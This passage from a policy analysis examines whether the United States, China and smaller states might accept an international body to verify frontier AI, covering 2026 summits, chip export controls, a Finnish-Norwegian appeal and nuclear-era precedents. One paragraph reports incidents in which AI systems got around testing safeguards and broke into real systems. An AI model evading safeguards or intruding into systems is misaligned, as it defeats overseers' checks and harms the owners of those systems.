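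Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a short declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised talks on nuclear risks but left out AI. They also stressed "the principle of state consent" and warned the International Criminal Court and "other similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction, presumably because the court has tried to prosecute citizens of countries that never joined it, including Putin. A monitoring body whose members had all signed its charter would respect state consent, but all three leaders would probably make the same complaint about one that passed judgement on outsiders, as Trager's proposed standards body would.

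### How much Trump and Xi are offering

Trump made his clearest statement about openness just after the September summit. He said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He was "not looking to open it up", he said, because the United States was leading by at least a year. That comes close to refusing inspection. It also fits the repeated game described earlier, in which a government that believes it has a decisive lead has little reason to keep a promise of restraint.

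A country that is behind gives up less by calling for restraint. If the United States and China both stopped at the same limit on training runs, China could catch up to that limit while the United States waited. Xi's statements have been consistent, from a July speech in favour of shared rules and technical standards to his remarks in Shenzhen. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he proposed jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Misuse usually means what criminals and terrorists do, so the proposal would restrain other people more than it would restrain China.

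China would show its intentions much more clearly by offering to declare its own large clusters. It has instead put its effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no power to monitor compute. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing's aim in the summits is to keep talking and put off decisions. The same article reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it pledged to buy in 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised to buy.

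The United States has not acted as if it expected an agreement soon either. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The administration was responding to a scandal at Nvidia over suspected Chinese spying, so the timing is weak evidence of its views on AI safety.

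The chip limits both help and hinder a monitoring body. To enforce a ban on renting to Chinese companies, data centre operators have to find out who their customers are and who controls them, and inspectors would need the same information. But the limits also leave less to threaten China with. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200s it could still buy under licence because it wanted to build up its own chip industry. Restoring its access to the best chips could be a generous reward for joining, but Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips".

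### The governments that asked for verification

The strongest support for a monitoring body comes from smaller powers. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal with other governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The appeal asks companies to accept testing and independent evaluation before they release models, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability.

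The signatories promised only to explore, and did not say what the institution would verify, whether it could inspect anything, or what states would do after they met. The call's thresholds concern what AI systems can do, which is harder to measure from outside than the number of chips in a building. The call's request for shared incident reports is more definite, and the signatories could begin sharing them among themselves.

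Twenty-two leaders had signed when the Finnish president's office published the text. They came from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and from the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed as the Commission's president, which does not commit the EU's member states. The published list does not include France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States or China, though other leaders could still sign.

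### Whether an incident would change minds

Trump's statements are some evidence that willingness can shift quickly. Within eight weeks, he went from refusing to slow down to promising joint guardrails. In between, he replaced the White House's cyber director because of technical outages in the United States, and voters from both parties showed in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited building of data centres. Some of the pressure now comes from the industry. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of superintelligent AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the warning and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

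What governments have done in the past is better evidence. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station until workers at a Swedish plant noticed the fallout two days later. That September, members of the IAEA adopted a convention requiring countries to report such accidents promptly. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which came into force a month later. Negotiators worked quickly partly because the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents the year before.

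That precedent is encouraging for the incident channel but less so for inspection. The convention let countries decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and it gave nobody the right to enter a reactor. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the closest the United States and the Soviet Union ever came to nuclear war, had a similar result. Within a year they had set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban described earlier, which avoided the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests. They did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

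Judging by these cases, a serious AI accident would probably get the incident channel working and might produce a treaty on reporting, but it would not be enough to get inspectors into American and Chinese data centres.

An incident could also make the two governments less willing. Bessent has argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using is for American laboratories to keep their lead. If the next serious cyberattack relied on a Chinese model, Washington might conclude that it needed to train a stronger one quickly. The effect would depend largely on whether both governments saw the event as an accident that could happen to either of them, like Chernobyl, or as something the other had done.

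Smaller incidents have already happened. The Finnish-Norwegian call refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. These incidents helped prompt the call, but two months later Trump was still telling other leaders that he opposed global rules. Believers in a fast shift can fairly reply that there has not yet been an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, though this also makes their view hard to test in advance.

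### Whether the chip suppliers could act first

The countries that control the chip supply could act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Of the five that Trager counts on, the Netherlands and Germany signed the September call, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not. The call addresses UN members, and Taiwan is not one. A treaty open only to UN members would leave out the factories in Taiwan of TSMC, the main maker of advanced chips. Taiwan could still accept inspections without being a member. The IAEA has inspected nuclear material there for decades, although Taiwan does not belong to it.

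In principle, the Netherlands could act alone by stopping ASML's sales of lithography machines. This would work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had, at least until they needed spare parts or ASML's engineers. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China for years, which shows that it will give up exports for security reasons, but it did so at American urging. Restricting sales to factories that supply American companies would mean defying the United States, which guarantees Dutch security.

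Dutch ministers have also seen how China can retaliate. In autumn 2025 they issued an order that let them overrule the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order within two months. China still limits exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, and could use those limits against any country that withheld machines or materials.

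A less risky step would be for the signatories to open their own large data centres to one another's inspectors and record every advanced chip in them. They would give up much less by doing this than the United States or China would, so it would be weak evidence of what those two would accept. But it would train inspectors and show how much they can learn about a company's models from a visit, which American and Chinese officials would want to know before they let anyone in. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would be useful places to start because both host data centres for foreign companies. However, Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and if he keeps to that, the signatories will have fewer large sites to inspect.
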